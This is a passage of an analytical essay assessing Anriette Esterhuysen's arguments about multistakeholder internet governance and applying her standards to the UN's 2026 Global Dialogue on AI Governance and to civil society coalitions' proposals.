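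Esterhuysen replies that companies do not need a multistakeholder process to get what they want. She argues that capture harms social justice most when companies deal directly with governments and shape policy and investment themselves. She asks whether a more open process could expose such deals, especially at the national level, by bringing in smaller companies that compete with the global platforms. Her example is Brazil's Marco Civil, which she says makes lobbying more transparent because companies have to use an established mechanism.

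This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that ending multistakeholder processes would end corporate influence. Ending them would remove the only meetings where some NGOs can confront a company in front of officials. But it does not address Gleckman's objection. On his account, joining these bodies gave companies respectability and a direct part in governing, which lobbying alone could not provide. If private lobbying had given them everything they wanted, they would have had little reason to join.

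Her admission that companies have the same influence with or without the approach weakens the reply further, because it implies that the UN's endorsement could not have made them stronger. She could answer that the UN endorsed the approach in name only, and that a process in which governments and NGOs really debated with companies would work differently. That may be true, but companies benefit from the version that exists.

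Her claim that open processes can expose lobbying is plausible but incomplete. A company can attend a public hearing and also see the minister privately. To expose the private meeting, someone has to publish the minister's diary or make the company report its contacts. Neither the twelve São Paulo steps nor her six conditions require this. Gleckman proposes that multistakeholder groups working with the UN disclose their members, funding and possible conflicts of interest. Esterhuysen could adopt these rules without giving up anything she defends. A harder question for her is whether some companies should be excluded altogether, as the tobacco companies were.

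Relations between companies and their home governments complicate both positions. Betancourt and Esterhuysen warned in 2025 about corporate and state power converging in the United States, and Cassa and Esterhuysen extend the point to big technology companies and the states where they are based. In a multistakeholder meeting, such a company and its government may count as two voices while pursuing the same interest. Excluding the companies would not solve this, because the government could argue their case for them. A UN negotiation would have to include the powerful state that, as Chami herself complains, threatens sanctions against countries that reject its rules on digital trade.

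### Mueller's case for self-governance

Milton Mueller, an American internet governance scholar, thinks the multistakeholder approach hides how much power states should give up, whereas Chami and Gleckman think it takes too much power from states. In a keynote that the Internet Governance Project (2024) published, he argued that the people who created ICANN and the main technical bodies talked about privatisation and wanted the internet community to govern itself. They adopted the word "multistakeholder" only during WSIS, when they needed to defend ICANN to governments and NGOs at the UN.

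Mueller considers the label empty because it does not specify who decides. Any organisation can invite a lot of people and call itself multistakeholder. He thinks the real achievement was to give a transnational community of engineers, companies, users and activists direct authority over domain names and internet addresses. He wants supporters to defend that arrangement openly as an alternative to state power, and he considers NETmundial+10 a "flop" by this standard.

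Esterhuysen also wants organisers to be clear about who decides. But Mueller wants the community to make the final decision, at least on the internet's technical coordination, while Esterhuysen accepts many arrangements that leave that decision to lawmakers.

Mueller's model has worked for domain names, though he admits that ICANN was "a mess" for its first twelve years. He also explains that it would be hard to copy, because domain names were new and no government except the United States had authority over them. He accepts that the existing internet bodies could not take on content moderation or digital currencies, for which he expects looser networks of platforms, fact-checkers and, sometimes, states. Self-governance seems unlikely to help with the problems Esterhuysen cares about most. A poor community that cannot afford mobile data, for example, needs a regulator with power over the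 operator. Self-governance would not satisfy Chami either, since the companies she wants to restrain belong to Mueller's community.

### Forums that avoid arguments

Esterhuysen's remaining criticisms are of global forums, including some she has helped to run. She doubts that global communications governance has become democratic, partly because a few internet companies hold so much power. Even parts of the UN sometimes treat these companies as the equals of states.

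Civil society also split over the multistakeholder approach. Her example is a mailing list for civil society groups at the IGF, where people with very different politics debated and planned together for years after WSIS. The list declined as activists took sides for or against the approach. She thinks people in this dispute often overlook whether the approach has improved democratic debate.

The forums tend to avoid disagreement. She told Bot Populi readers that the July 2025 WSIS event was good at bringing together regulators, local innovators and development funders. But its sessions were too short, she said, and its organisers seemed more interested in gathering people than in asking why digital inequality was growing for many of them. She thought the IGF handled such debates better, but still not well enough. At a workshop during the WSIS event (transcribed in Digital Watch's *Knowledge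 Café*, 2025), she reported her table's warning against using these processes "as echo chambers".

Cassa and Esterhuysen tell the IGF to stop using platitudes such as "Internet for all" as themes and to take up militarisation, taxation, surveillance and corporate accountability. They also criticise how the forum produces its main written output, the "Messages" from each annual meeting. Staff and volunteers select these overnight from workshop organisers' submissions. Cassa and Esterhuysen consider this process good enough to tell the public what people discussed, but too weak to stand up to scrutiny in other international bodies. More seriously, they warn that the multistakeholder approach itself risks "legitimising the status quo" and say it cannot replace accountable government.

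They found that some past evaluations of the IGF read like promotional material. They recommend an independent assessment that would ask people outside the forum's community what they know about it and need from it.

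## What her argument implies for AI governance

Esterhuysen wrote in her 2024 GISWatch essay that artificial intelligence "is not at the top of this author's priorities". She called it an old issue that deserves the concern it attracts, because it shows how shortsighted people have been about technology and its governance. Her top priority was the planet and the livelihoods of those who live on it.

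For new technology in general, she said innovators should apply the precautionary principle, guarding against serious harm before there is full proof of it. They should also assess the social, human rights and environmental effects before roll-out. She expected this to require incentives, bottom-up solutions and "at times top-down regulation". She did not say who should carry out the assessments or what should happen to a product that does badly in one.

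She has made few public statements on AI since then. IT for Change's programme for the 2026 WSIS Forum, an annual UN event, lists her as moderator of an 8 July panel on data justice and AI. It includes the panel's questions, such as what hinders data justice in the current world economy, but not her answers.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by her organisation, APC, comments on a draft report by a UN advisory body. APC wanted a halt to risky AI development beyond a threshold defined in advance, and argued that mitigation is not enough because some risks are unacceptable. It asked for "built-in mechanisms for participation" instead of participation as an add-on. Betancourt and Esterhuysen made the same complaint about the Global Digital Compact a year later. APC was also wary of creating a new UN body for AI while existing ones lacked money and political support. The comments carry no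 individual's name, so they show APC's position and not necessarily Esterhuysen's.

### An AI law made her way

Esterhuysen's account of lawmaking, in which everyone affected joins the debate and legislators decide, is fairly easy to apply to AI. Suppose a parliament wants companies to assess the risks of AI systems before welfare offices use them to judge claims. The responsible committee would hold hearings before drafting the law. It would ask the companies which tests they already run and which they would run only if the law required it. It would also hear from people whose claims a system had wrongly refused and from the caseworkers expected to correct its mistakes. Small firms could say what an assessment would cost them.

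The committee would publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting comments along with the draft, and parliament would vote after a second round.

Precaution also requires that someone be able to stop a system before its release. Discussion alone cannot ensure this if the company is free to ignore it. A regulator with legal powers could, and Esterhuysen's essay leaves room for one. If she also wants authorities to respond to the people they consult, the regulator should publish the assessment, take comments on it and give reasons for its decision.

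Companies would object that publication reveals trade secrets, or weaknesses that attackers could use. This is sometimes true, and the regulator could then publish only a summary. But NGOs would then comment on the summary while the company and the regulator discussed the full document in private. It is unclear from Esterhuysen's writing how much secrecy she would accept.

### The UN's first dialogue on AI

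Her standards can be applied to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The judgement here is based on those standards and is not her own.

Governments promised the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, and the UN General Assembly set its rules in *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). It is a forum on international cooperation on matters such as safety, human rights and the gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries. Military AI is outside its scope. It meets once a year for at most two days.

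The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. They identify the main topics and draft a summary. After the second meeting, governments will try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, which will feed into a UN review of the compact. The co-chairs who run those talks must take other stakeholders' contributions into account, but only governments have to agree. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the second meeting will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea.

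Esterhuysen accepts that governments may decide after an open debate, so leaving the decision to them does not in itself fail her test. Her test is whether the debate is open and whether governments respond to it.

The Dialogue was well attended, though the counts differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 stakeholder organisations. In the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a speaker at a press appearance during the meeting put the number of participants above 4,000 and mentioned more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, that civil society sent more than any other group, and that the United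 States took little or no part in the Dialogue.

In April, ahead of the Dialogue, 32 civil society organisations, including APC and IT for Change, sent the co-chairs a letter, which appears as Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked for at least half the time to go to non-governmental participants, and for sessions in which those participants and governments could respond to one another on the spot.

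According to the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, governments had a two-hour plenary on the first day, followed by a one-hour multistakeholder plenary. On the second afternoon, each group had an hour and a half. In the thematic sessions, according to the United Nations, governments and others could make remarks after the opening discussion if they had signed up beforehand. Civil society did speak this way, and the digital rights group Access Now prepared its *Oral Statement* (2026) for the session on human rights. But a series of prepared statements is close to the kind of consultation that Betancourt and Esterhuysen said was not dialogue.

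Five civil society coalitions gave their own account three weeks later, in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs and called the meeting an important start. They also found that chances for governments and others to engage directly "remained limited", and that women and Indigenous peoples were not well enough represented. They asked the UN to tell speakers when it had put them on the list and to announce changes to panels at least two weeks ahead, which suggests problems with basic organisation. The coalitions had been campaigning for more speaking time, so they were not neutral, but the timetable supports part of their complaint.

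The Dialogue did worse on feedback. The April letter asked for reports explaining how the organisers dealt with each contribution and where people disagreed, but the General Assembly's rules require only a summary. In August, Aneja and Gupta still found it unclear how far the organisers would act on the suggestions they had invited about the Dialogue's design.

The summary has since come out. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI holds promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks; gaps in computing power, skills and data persist; human rights, especially children's, need protection; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Almost anyone could agree with these points. An NGO that had proposed banning a particular use of AI could not tell from them whether any government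 had considered the idea, or which governments opposed it.

By Esterhuysen's standards, the Geneva Dialogue was an improvement on UN consultations that most governments do not attend, but it gave participants little assurance that they would get an answer, in the room or afterwards. It also had difficulty meeting her condition that a process be fit for purpose. In *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*, Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier (2026) credit the co-chairs with organising the event in just over six months, but see "a glaring lack of clarity" about what the Dialogue is for and how it relates to other AI summits.

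The General Assembly was stricter about the scientific panel it created in the same resolution. The panel's 40 members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their term. The resolution has no such rule for the companies and NGOs that speak at the Dialogue, although critics of corporate capture have long asked for one.

### Two coalitions, two sets of demands

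Esterhuysen has ties to two of the coalitions that tried to influence the Dialogue. APC belongs to the Global Digital Rights Coalition, and she has written as a member of the Global Digital Justice Forum, whose secretariat is IT for Change. Both coalitions sent submissions on 7 May 2026, and neither submission lists her as an author.

The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), which has 25 member organisations, bases its proposals on international human rights law. It wanted the Dialogue to recommend "red lines", meaning bans on uses of AI that cannot comply with that law, and guidelines for checking AI systems for harm to human rights throughout their life cycle. It also wanted different countries' rules to be compatible, and recommended the São Paulo guidelines for running the discussions.

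The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) starts from inequality between countries. The Forum asked governments to adopt "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate negotiations under which all countries share a duty but some owe more than others. It proposed international public funding for a network of AI research centres in the global South, which it called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. It argued that companies' voluntary safety commitments had failed and that binding rules should replace them. It also blamed international rules on trade, tax and intellectual property for limiting what poorer countries can do.

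The two programmes are compatible, but they would change different things. A company could respect every red line the Rights Coalition proposed and still pay little tax in the countries where it sells its products. The Forum's research centres would give those countries more capacity of their own, but only if governments found the money. The Forum says public finance for development is in crisis.

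They agree much more about procedure. Both asked for half the time to go to non-governmental participants, for real-time exchanges, and for a civil society representative to work with the co-chairs. IT for Change signed the April letter, which recommended the São Paulo guidelines, although its deputy director, Nandini Chami, objects to treating digital corporations as equal stakeholders. The signature does not mean Chami has changed her mind, but it suggests that people who disagree about the multistakeholder approach can agree on how to run a UN meeting.

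However, their shared request to reserve half the speaking time for non-governmental speakers could give large AI developers more time, because "non-governmental" includes companies. The Forum seems to have seen this problem, because it also asked for separate consultations with civil society, whose views might otherwise be "drowned out in broader multistakeholder spaces".

The Rights Coalition's treatment of safety is less convincing. It wanted the Dialogue to move beyond a "narrow focus on 'AI safety'" and address existing harms, such as the exploitation of data workers and online violence against women, "rather than hypothetical future risks". Those harms are real, but safety also concerns the present. Hickok and her co-authors report that the UN's scientific panel found that AI already allows more sophisticated cyberattacks and makes attacking cheaper. This is a safety problem and an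 existing harm, and a hospital in a poor country may be less able to defend itself than a bank in a rich one.

### Few builders, many users

Supporters of the multistakeholder approach often argue that AI governance should learn from the internet. At the Geneva meeting, a panellist listed in the transcript only as Jason, evidently Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative, gave three reasons in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*: developers train AI models on data from the internet, people use the models through it, and the models increasingly rely on it to work with other services. He concluded that AI governance can draw on more than twenty years of experience, and recommended inclusive processes, human rights law as a common standard, and priorities that start with the communities at most risk.

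This shows that the two technologies are connected, but not that the same people hold power over them. The internet consists of many networks, and a technical standard is useful only if their operators adopt it. Engineers at one company therefore have a practical reason to persuade engineers elsewhere. An AI company can train and release a model without such agreement. Hickok and her co-authors write that a handful of companies and countries hold the most advanced capabilities, and that decisions about training data, safety and release remain largely outside public oversight. Many existing AI rules also depend on cooperation from the companies they are meant to control.

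Nanjira Sambuli, a technology policy researcher, raised doubts about multistakeholder governance in the Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021). She wrote that the approach had often worked for narrow technical standards, but that ethics, rights and development bring in people with conflicting political beliefs. She also warned that if a forum cannot enforce anything, powerful governments and companies can move the real decisions to a more exclusive one.

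ICANN is therefore a poor template for AI governance. Esterhuysen's hypothetical hearing on mobile prices is a better one because, like AI governance, it involves a few powerful companies, many customers and a regulator who can change the rules. But a mobile operator needs a licence and masts in the country it serves. A small country's regulator has much less power over a company that trained its AI model abroad, and it may not have the staff to test the model.

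Such a country has more influence over how its own institutions use AI. Another panellist in Geneva, who works with AI companies, described a large non-profit health system in the United States that combines large language models with smaller ones, some of its own and some from outside suppliers. Someone in that organisation has to choose each system and decide what it may do. Patients and nurses could take part in those choices even though they have no say in how the original developer trained its model. Aneja and Gupta suggest that governments and civil society could use purchasing standards, disclosure requirements and incident reporting. A health ministry could, for example, refuse to buy a diagnostic system until the supplier showed how well it worked for local patients.

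This would bring Esterhuysen's method closer to the people an AI system affects, but it would also mean many more meetings. Sambuli counted about 600 non-binding technology governance initiatives in 2021 and thought just choosing which to join could be a full-time job. An NGO with three staff would also have to follow what hospitals, schools and welfare offices buy.
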